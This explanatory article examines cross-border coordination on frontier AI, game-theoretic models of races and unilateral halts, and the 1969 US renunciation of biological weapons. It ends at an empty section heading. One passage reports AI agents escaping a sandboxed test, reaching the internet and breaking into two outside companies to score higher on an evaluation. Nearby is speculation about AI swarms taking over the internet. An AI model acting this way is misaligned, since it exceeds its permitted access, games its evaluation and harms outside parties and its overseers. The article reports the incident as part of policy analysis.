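# Cross-border coordination on AI and the effect of unilateral bans

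## What coordination on AI means, and what a unilateral halt is

Coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments or companies adjust what they do with the technology to what the others do. It can range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a treaty that bans a class of systems. A unilateral halt occurs when one country, profession or company stops an activity without an agreement that others will stop. It may be a legal ban or a voluntary pause. A halt declared temporary or open to review is a moratorium.

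Coordination and unilateral halts matter most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The signatories expected AI to take over much of AI research before long, and they wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat.

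### Who would have to take part

Governments can pass laws, control exports and sign treaties, and only they can bind an unwilling company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds that governments should decide how fast AI advances. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the company's view that no single lab, company or interest group should determine the pace.

The companies hold the models and know what is in training. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers what they could do together voluntarily, such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. The paper examines American antitrust law as an obstacle. Arrangements between competitors are suspect under that law, which may deter companies from making them even where cooperation would clearly help. Antitrust law makes it easier for a company to stop alone than together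 with others, because stopping alone requires no arrangement with a competitor.

Coordination on AI involves chip makers because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised processors. Sastry and colleagues see chips as the natural place to apply a limit because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. Their work is one of 43 that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

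### What they could coordinate on

The lightest form of coordination is for governments to tell one another when something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two governments also expect to share practices for testing models before release. These steps don't require either government to slow AI development.

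Common safety standards require more, because a company has to change how it works. One example is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, who check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments and examine the training process as well as the finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic, the company he heads, which makes the Claude models, committed to using embedded evaluators without waiting for others.

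Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The July statement is a modest call for pacing. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting the pace, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the statement too soft. Zvi quotes him as objecting that security measures are futile once AI systems improve themselves in earnest, and that the way to deal with such systems is to avoid building them.

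In a coordinated pause, several parties stop under the same conditions and can check on one another. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that this would require well-funded developers at or near the frontier in more than one country, a shared trigger, a rule for lifting the pause, and someone to adjudicate. The parties would also need a way to verify that the others are keeping their promises. Verification is the hard part because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs also have ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states can build verification systems, but adds that the infrastructure and trust took decades to develop.

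*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for such a pause, called a Compute Pause Button. It would block any training run above a ceiling on computation. The paper cites 10²⁵ operations as a figure that regulatory proposals often use as an initial threshold. Chips would have limits built into their hardware, a registry would track them from factory to user, and export controls and production quotas would regulate the supply. The ceiling would have to fall over time because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready for use, and it does not assume that the political will exists.

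A prohibition goes furthest because it makes the ban the default. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until stated conditions were met. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reported more than 50,000 signatories.

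### Why the risk crosses borders

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and Axios notes that these open-weight models push advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without having the stronger model's weights, which engineers call distillation. In the spring of 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Axios, in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), lists this accusation among several hostile American steps around the time of a presidential visit. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz summarises, found that Soviet spies got through even the security of Los Alamos,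 and he expects the key ideas of AI to leak at a similar rate.

Harm from AI also crosses borders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack did not depend on where the victims' servers were. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He is well informed and has a company to run, but this is a guess, and he offers no measurements to support it. There is already evidence for the milder claim that AI built in one country can affect security in others. Claude Mythos, a model built by a single company, Anthropic, in one country, found security flaws that had gone unnoticed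 for nearly two decades in software used around the world. Amodei says the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

A country that stops building frontier AI therefore removes the danger from its own future systems and keeps the danger from everyone else's.

### Four kinds of unilateral halt

People use the word "ban" for measures that stop quite different things.

A ban on a service keeps a product away from a country's users. Italy's data protection authority imposed one on ChatGPT in 2023. The developer can still build new models, so the ban has little effect on frontier AI development, though it may change the terms on which the developer returns to the market.

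A ban on development forbids the work itself. When people argue about whether a halt would make a country fall behind, they mean this kind of ban. The instructive examples come from other fields. In 1969, for instance, the United States renounced biological weapons.

When a company pauses, it binds only itself, and its managers can lift the pause whenever they like. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. Zvi, citing a podcast in which Altman spoke, describes the pause as at least partial.

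The fourth kind is withdrawing access from foreigners. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the United States Senate for Anthropic, said that the company bars users in China and, since September 2025, companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China. Chhabra presented this as a matter of national security, as part of keeping China from closing the gap in AI. Such a step restrains others while development at home continues at full speed, and it gives the foreigners who lose access a reason to build a substitute.

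In practice these measures overlap, and an export control can act as a temporary ban. Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable to everyone for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls.

### The two claims

Some argue that whoever halts alone gives the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic warned that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and it judged that a pause by one lab would do little besides change who the front-runner is. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, agrees about a single company but says stopping may be a responsible course for frontier developers as a group. On competition between states, Anthropic argued in a separate essay that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules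 and norms for everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

Another part of this view is that a state that has already stopped has nothing left to offer in exchange for the other side stopping. The other side can then carry on as a free rider, gaining from others' restraint while showing none itself.

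The argument's strength depends on facts that its supporters tend to assume. The rival must be close enough behind to take the lead, must be less careful, and must be able to keep its speed without a leader to follow. A rival that relies on distillation, published methods and the knowledge that something can be done may slow down when the leader does. Much of this argument also comes from companies that would lose revenue in a pause.

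The opposing view is that a halt shows good faith, sets a norm and makes agreement easier. On this view, the party that stops proves its sincerity by accepting a disadvantage, and others can no longer use the excuse that nobody else is holding back. Amodei, who rejects pausing, gives the fullest account of how example works among companies. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those firms almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in believing this, but after Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman's promise reciprocated a unilateral step, but it concerned a fairly undemanding measure and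 came from a rival in the same country, so it is weak evidence of whether a foreign government would match a demanding one.

Good faith also has to be recognizable to the other side. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, noted that Amodei called for a slower pace while also supporting keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing may not see a slowdown as restraint if it leaves the American advantage in place.

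Both claims can be true, since a country that halts might lose some of its lead and still make a treaty more likely. The important question is then how large each effect is.

### Five questions for every case

To find that out one has to put the same questions to each halt, whatever the technology.

1. Was the halting party the leader? A leader gives up an advantage. A laggard may be giving up something it could not have had.
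2. What did the halt cost it? A state that abandons a weapon its generals did not want has not shown much about what it would do with one they prized.
3. Could others see it? If they could not, they had only the halting party's word, and neither trust nor imitation had much to rest on.
4. Could others replace the lost activity? The share of it that reappears elsewhere because of the halt is leakage. At full leakage the world runs the same risk as before, under different management.
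5. Did others follow, and did the result last? Rivals may match a halt and go back on it a few years later. They may also have stopped for reasons of their own.

Formal models of races and bargaining give reasons to expect particular answers, but only cases can show how often the expected answer turns up.

### What historical analogies can and cannot bear

There are few cases, and only very recent ones concern frontier AI. Hatz offers the best guide to using them, since she reviewed 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists the differences that critics raise between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that states controlled from early on. AI is general-purpose software that private companies build and sell across the economy, and it changes faster than institutions do. The bomb's power was clear after Hiroshima, whereas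 governments still disagree about what AI might do.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without being close. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and it makes bold proposals thinkable, because serious people once made equally bold ones. It also provides warnings, because if a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, the reason is worth knowing. This seems right, but Hatz left out works that drew no recommendations from the comparison, so her sample leans towards authors who had already found it useful.

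The more awkward limits of historical lessons concern evidence. Several writers Hatz reviewed point out that history offers no counterfactuals, that a lesson may rest on a single case, and that the record may be biased. The Baruch Plan illustrates the lack of counterfactuals. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. One possible conclusion is that a leading power's offer of restraint does not move a determined rival. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think Moscow saw the plan as a scheme to lock in American dominance, which would mean that the terms were at fault. There is no way to test whether the Soviet Union would have accepted better terms.

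The historical record favors famous cases. Successful moratoriums leave treaties, anniversaries and a literature, and spectacular failures such as the Baruch Plan are remembered too, but a small halt that nobody copied and that lapsed after a year may leave hardly any record. We therefore cannot estimate the next halt's odds from the share of successes among famous cases. We can still use these cases to learn how a halt spread or failed to spread, and what had to be in place for that to happen. Those lessons deserve more trust when they come from commercial technologies where rivals could easily take over the business, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, than when a few governments owned everything that mattered.

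## What theory predicts when one party stops first

Suppose two countries, A and B, are both building frontier AI, and each must decide whether to race or stop without knowing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, represents how much each outcome is worth to a country with a number called a payoff. In this example, a country that races while the other stops gets 5, because it takes the lead. If both stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend a great deal and neither pulls ahead. A country that stops alone gets 0.

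With these numbers, A should race whatever it expects B to do. If B stops, racing gets A 5 instead of 3, and if B races, it gets A 1 instead of 0. B can reason the same way, so both race and end up with 1 each, when they would have had 3 each if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The party that stops first is worse off, and the other has no reason to follow because racing is still its best response.

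### The belief that changes the game

These payoffs leave out the risk that racing ends badly for everyone. Suppose both governments believe the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if one country races and 12 percent if both do. Suppose also that a catastrophe would lower each government's payoff by 30 points, wherever it began.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff, no catastrophe | A's payoff, catastrophe costs 30 |
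|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Stop | 5 | 2 |
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | −2.6 |
| Stop | Race | 0 | −3 |

A country still does better by racing if the other races, by 0.4 points, but it now does better by stopping if the other stops, by 1 point. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, in which each side wants to stop if it is confident enough that the other will. Here A should stop if it puts the chance of B stopping above 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent.

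If A expects to lose 21 points in a catastrophe, it should stop only if it is at least 85 percent sure that B will stop too. If the expected loss is below 20 points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If it is above 50, A should stop even if it is certain that B will race.

Those two limits depend on different beliefs. A government has to believe that racing alone would endanger itself to leave the prisoner's dilemma, whereas stopping regardless of its rival requires it to believe that its own racing adds substantially to the danger the rival already creates. A government may think AI is very dangerous and still see no point in stopping alone, because it expects the disaster to come from the other country's laboratories anyway. Both governments also have to be worried, because if B dismisses the risk, B races, and A, knowing this, does better to race too.

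Published models differ on this point. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that assumption, a state that pauses while the other races must lose. But this measure of security doesn't account for catastrophe, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

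Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the harm a catastrophe would do, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. They assume that a state which wins by racing loses control of its AI 15 percent of the time. By their formulas, if two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, the race becomes an assurance game once the harm exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it is also possible that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

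The figure of 8.9 is less encouraging than it looks, because a state that "pauses" in this model is closer to pacing than to halting. It still develops AI, slowly and with full precautions, and at parity it beats a racing rival about 18 percent of the time. If stopping meant no chance of winning, even the worst catastrophe would not justify stopping against a racing rival, since the rival would bring the same 15 percent risk either way. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show concern, but none required a government to give up a lead. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

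### When the parties meet again

Rivals usually face the same choice more than once, and this can sustain a joint stop even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both have stopped, and each will race forever if it catches the other racing. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Let T be the payoff for racing while the other stops (5 in the example), R the payoff when both stop (3) and P the payoff when both race (1). Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is high if the government is patient and expects the contest to continue. A country that keeps its word gets R in every round, while a cheat gets T once and P ever after. Keeping one's word pays if

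δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the example, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. Secrecy makes this condition harder to meet. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheating party collects T in each of them, and δ^k must be at least 0.5. With three hidden rounds, δ must be at least about 0.79.

The condition explains how a joint stop can last, but someone still has to start it. Suppose both are racing, and A stops for one round in the hope that B will follow in the next. If B doesn't, A goes back to racing. Call the payoff for stopping alone S (0 in the example). The attempt costs P − S, or 1 point. If B follows, both gain R − P, or 2 points, in every later round. The attempt is worth making if the chance that B follows is greater than

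(P − S)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P))

At δ = 0.6 this is one in three, and at δ = 0.9 it is about 6 percent. A patient country should therefore be willing to try even when success is unlikely. But this holds only if A can rejoin the race where it left off. If A would lose its lead by losing a round, S is far below zero and the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

### Leakage, and what others do with the room

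A halt that nobody joins may still reduce the total amount of dangerous work. How much it does so depends on leakage:

net reduction = cut × (1 − leakage)

Suppose a country carries out 60 of the world's 100 units of frontier training and then stops. If others add 15 units because it stopped, leakage is 15/60, or 25 percent, and the net reduction is 60 × 0.75 = 45 units.

Leakage can also be negative. Followers may have been advancing faster because a leader was ahead of them, and they lose this help when the leader stops. If their work shrinks by 12 units, leakage is −20 percent and the net reduction is 60 × 1.2 = 72 units, more than the 60 the country gave up. The dispute over what China would do if the United States slowed alone is largely about whether leakage would be positive or negative, and how large it would be.

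The formula counts activity, which is only a rough guide to danger. If each of the 15 units that reappear is four times as dangerous as a unit that stopped, the halt does not reduce the total danger, even with leakage at only 25 percent. This reasoning is behind Anthropic's warning that a slowdown may help the least cautious developers.

Environmental economists have studied leakage for decades, because countries that share an atmosphere have a similar problem. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three effects. It may free-ride, doing less because others have done more. Its industries may expand as production shifts towards it, which they call carbon leakage. Its income may also change, which changes how much it is willing to pay for a cleaner environment. The leakage in the formula above is the sum of all three.

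### Hoel's model of the good example

In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) asked what happens when one country cuts a shared pollutant by more than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003) presents a simplified version of the model in *Unilateral actions*. Each country benefits from the total reduction, whoever makes it, but pays only for its own. Each further unit of reduction brings less benefit and costs more than the one before. A self-interested country therefore stops cutting when the next unit would cost it more than it would gain.

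Suppose two countries are reducing pollution. Let q be the total reduction and qᵢ the reduction by country i. Each country's benefit is 12q − q²/2 and its cost is qᵢ²/2. Country 1's best choice is (12 − q₂)/2 and country 2's is (12 − q₁)/2, so both cut 4, for a total of 8. Now suppose country 1 cuts 6 to set a good example. Because the air is cleaner, further reductions are worth less to country 2, which lowers its cut from 4 to 3. Country 1's two extra units raise the total by only one, to 9, so leakage is 50 percent. Country 1 is 6.5 points worse off than before and country 2 is 7 points better off.

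Harm still falls whenever benefits and costs have these general shapes. As country 2 cuts less, its next unit of reduction becomes cheaper, so it stops scaling back its cuts before it has offset all of country 1's reduction.

Negotiations can reverse this result. The deal a country can get depends on how well off it would be if the talks failed. If country 1 has already committed to an extra cut, its fallback is poor, while its partner's is good because the partner benefits from that cut without giving anything in return. The partner therefore agrees to do less, and country 1 has to do more. If cuts are expensive for country 1, it may add less than its partner withholds.

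Suppose country 1's costs are four times as steep as in the example. Economists often assume that bargainers reach the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Under that rule, the countries agree to cut 8.4 units in total. If country 1 has first committed itself to cutting one unit more than its own interest requires, they agree to cut 8.3. If the talks collapse, the commitment raises the total from 6.7 to 7.2. The early cut therefore protects against failed talks but slightly weakens a successful agreement. With equal costs, an early cut raises the negotiated total too.

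Brandt reports Hoel's conclusion that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government for a unilateral cut. In Hoel's model, other countries relax their own efforts when one makes a cut, because each further unit of restraint is worth less than the last. Whether the conclusion applies to AI depends on whether that assumption does. In the assurance game above, the final unit of restraint is worth the most. The risk falls from 12 percent to 10 when one of two racers stops, and from 10 percent to zero when the other stops too, so a country has more reason to stop once the other has done so. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, AI resembles the assurance game more than it resembles air pollution.

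Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, points out another limit: Hoel's framework is static. His countries also learn nothing from one another's conduct.

### Small steps and costly signals

Brandt changed that last assumption. Suppose the cost of cutting is similar everywhere, nobody knows what it is, and one country learns that it is low. That country can prove this to the others by cutting, and they may then cut more. A leading AI company might do something similar, since it knows its own models better than outsiders do. If it gave up real revenue to stop, others might conclude that the danger was greater than they had thought. But Brandt also found what he calls a curse of the initial mover. The country that goes first is likely to be the one that expects the largest response, so it has probably overestimated the response it will get.

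The American psychologist Charles Osgood was more hopeful. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule in a way the other can check, and invites a matching step without making its own conditional on one. It keeps taking steps for a while even if the other side does not respond, and takes larger ones if it does. Throughout, it keeps the means to retaliate, and if the other side exploits a concession, it responds firmly but proportionately. The design limits the loss from an unanswered move, P − S in the earlier formula, to an amount a government can bear several times.

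Svenn Lindskold, a social psychologist, and his colleagues tested GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose moves the experimenters had scripted. A partner that announced cooperative moves, carried them out and retaliated when exploited drew more cooperation than one that simply copied the volunteer's last move. This is decent evidence about people but weaker evidence about states, because the volunteers had little at stake, saw each move immediately and did not have to persuade generals or shareholders. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman traced four decades of American, Soviet and Chinese conduct and found that the three powers tended to reciprocate one another's behavior. Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the usual example of GRIT in practice.

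A small step is weak evidence of good intentions, because a rival with bad intentions could take it too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd centres his account in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) on this problem. A state may prefer a joint stop, or it may want the other side to stop so that it can race ahead. Both kinds of state will say the same things, so a state can show that it wants cooperation only by making a concession so large that the other kind would refuse to make it.

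In the two games above, a signal is credible if sending it means giving up between 4 and 5.6 points. A state with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gains 4 points if it tricks its rival into stopping, because it gets 5 instead of 1. It would therefore send any signal that required giving up less than 4, so such a signal can't show that a state is sincere. A state with the payoffs of the assurance game gains 5.6 points if its rival believes it and both stop, because it gets 3 instead of −2.6. If the signal required giving up more than that, even a sincere state wouldn't send it.

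Kydd's main historical test was the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Kydd argues that steps of this size, including Moscow's later acceptance of the loss of Eastern Europe, reassured Western leaders in a way that years of friendly speeches had not. The timing fits his argument, but the Soviet economy was in such trouble that the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice for Gorbachev than they appeared.

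In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest a milder signal for AI. A state could do safety research on its own and share the results with its rivals, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so sharing the research would be useful in any case. By Kydd's standard, however, sharing would reveal little about a state's intentions, because even a state determined to win the race has reason to share.

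### Models of the race itself

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

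More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The authors were surprised to find that more knowledge usually does too. The following figures come from their formulas for an enmity of 1, in a race where differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
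| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to gamble. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When enmity is low, it can also be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

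Later models added time, uncertainty and beliefs about danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which the parties can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND combined the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game in one model that includes beliefs about costs and about how soon general AI will arrive.

The most detailed treatment of slowing down is the work of two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. Meanwhile safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety there is a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks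 with its rival's, and λ a summary measure of how hazardous it is to race. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms cannot settle into pacing for good.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh work out a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the limits of the range at 0.5 and 1, and set λ at 0.9. If the leader slows down and the rival never does, the leader earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects this outcome. If the rival is willing to pace, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety.

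The leader gives up its lead to gain this safety. In the pacing strategy, it holds back while the follower advances at full speed, and once they are level they move forward together. When safety is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait at all. Amodei wants to slow down and keep China behind, but in this equilibrium he would get only the slowdown.

### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when teams know about their rivals, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes it more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so pacing is harder to sustain. They recommend the same embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The findings differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions only once,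 so they can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how much they need to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see their rivals do, which makes cheating less attractive. Frontier AI looks more like the second situation, since companies release new models every few months, but it would look like the first if one breakthrough decided the race.

The models also treat the parties as alike in some ways. The five uninformed teams in the Oxford model all choose the same level of safety, so the model leaves out the case that opponents of a unilateral halt worry about, in which the careful developer leaves and the careless ones remain. This limits how much support a halt gets from the model's finding that the risk would fall from 60 percent to 50 if one of those teams dropped out. Fudenberg and Koh's firms agree on the size of the risk, and safety improves at the same rate whatever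 they do. But if the firm that slows down also does most of the safety research, its slowdown could make safety improve faster, or end the research if the firm's revenue runs out.

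## Biological weapons: the American renunciation of 1969 and the convention of 1972

Biological weapons deliberately spread disease using bacteria, viruses or the poisons that living things produce. The United States began developing them during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that it would give them up, without waiting for any other country to do the same. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. At about the same time, the Soviet Union secretly began a huge expansion of its own programme.

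### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the decision in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a top-secret order that the U.S. Department of State has since published. None of its terms depended on what the Soviet Union did. The United States renounced the use of all biological weapons, including those that would only incapacitate their victims. It would cut its biological work back to research and development for defence, such as immunisation and safety measures, and the Secretary of Defense had to recommend what to do with the existing weapons.

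Researchers could still study how germs work as weapons if planning a defence required it. The armed forces also kept their chemical weapons, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon promised only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, and he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

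Kissinger's order did not mention toxins, which are nonliving poisons produced by living organisms, such as botulinum toxin. Some Pentagon officials wanted to class them as chemicals and keep them, but Nixon renounced them too in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stock of biological weapons, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

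### Why the United States stopped

Nixon wrote in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had reviewed these programmes comprehensively for over 15 years and that their objectives had become unclear. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had pressed for a review that spring. The public was also uneasy. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968 after a nerve gas trial, and in July 1969 newspapers reported a nerve gas leak at an American base on Okinawa. These chemical weapons accidents also drew attention to the germ programme.

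Many of the officials and scientists in the review saw little military use for biological weapons. An infection takes days to disable a soldier, and a change in the wind can carry the agent to the wrong people. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The other main argument concerned proliferation. The argument was that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, would be safer if nobody had biological ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, warned that germs could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a scale that otherwise required nuclear weapons, and that American research was showing them how.

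The weapons Nixon gave up appear to have worked. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, and field trials in the 1960s had shown that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. The fear of proliferation also makes sense only if the weapons worked. They were of little value to the United States because it had a substitute that most other countries lacked.

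### From the British draft to the convention

Britain had abandoned its own offensive programme in the 1950s. In the summer of 1969 it put a draft treaty on biological weapons before the disarmament conference in Geneva, where negotiators had until then dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union at first opposed separating them, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, but it changed its position in 1971 and then worked out the final text with the United States.

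The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may still keep anthrax to make a vaccine.

Historians at the U.S. Department of State write that Nixon meant the renunciation to make it easier for the Senate to approve both a convention on biological weapons and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate did not approve either until December 1974, after he had resigned.

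### Did the halt cause the treaty?

Kissinger's order of November 1969 ended the American biological weapons programme and directed the government to support the aims of a British draft treaty that was already three months old. The halt and American support for a treaty were therefore two parts of one decision. Leitenberg describes the American announcement before the British proposal, which makes the treaty look like a response to the halt.

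The renunciation and the convention also had common causes. If biological weapons were of little use to the United States and dangerous in other hands, it made sense to stop making them and to ask everyone else to stop. The fear of proliferation was a stronger argument for a treaty than for a unilateral halt, since destroying American weapons would not by itself prevent anyone else from building some.

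Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. The same review and the same conference covered them, but Nixon kept them, and a treaty banning them opened for signature only in 1993, more than two decades after the biological one. The American halt may be why the biological treaty came sooner, but the comparison cannot establish this. Governments may have valued chemical weapons more, which would explain both why Nixon kept them and why a treaty took so long.

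The halt probably did make the treaty possible as early as 1972. The United States could hardly have led negotiations for a ban while making biological weapons, and the British draft had little chance without American support. There is much less reason to think that the halt persuaded the Soviet Union. Moscow held out for some 16 months after Nixon's announcement, and its records on the question remain closed. It may have wanted better relations with Washington or seen that a treaty without inspections would not constrain it.

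### A treaty without inspectors

The convention has no verification system. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The Council first voted on such a complaint in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council declined to investigate.

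Britain's draft had included United Nations investigations of alleged use, but the superpowers left them out of the final text. American officials doubted that inspections could work, because a factory can use the same fermenters to grow germs for vaccines and for bombs. The weapons' low value had made them easy to renounce, and it also made a weak treaty easy to accept, since the officials thought a country that cheated would gain little.

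### The Soviet programme

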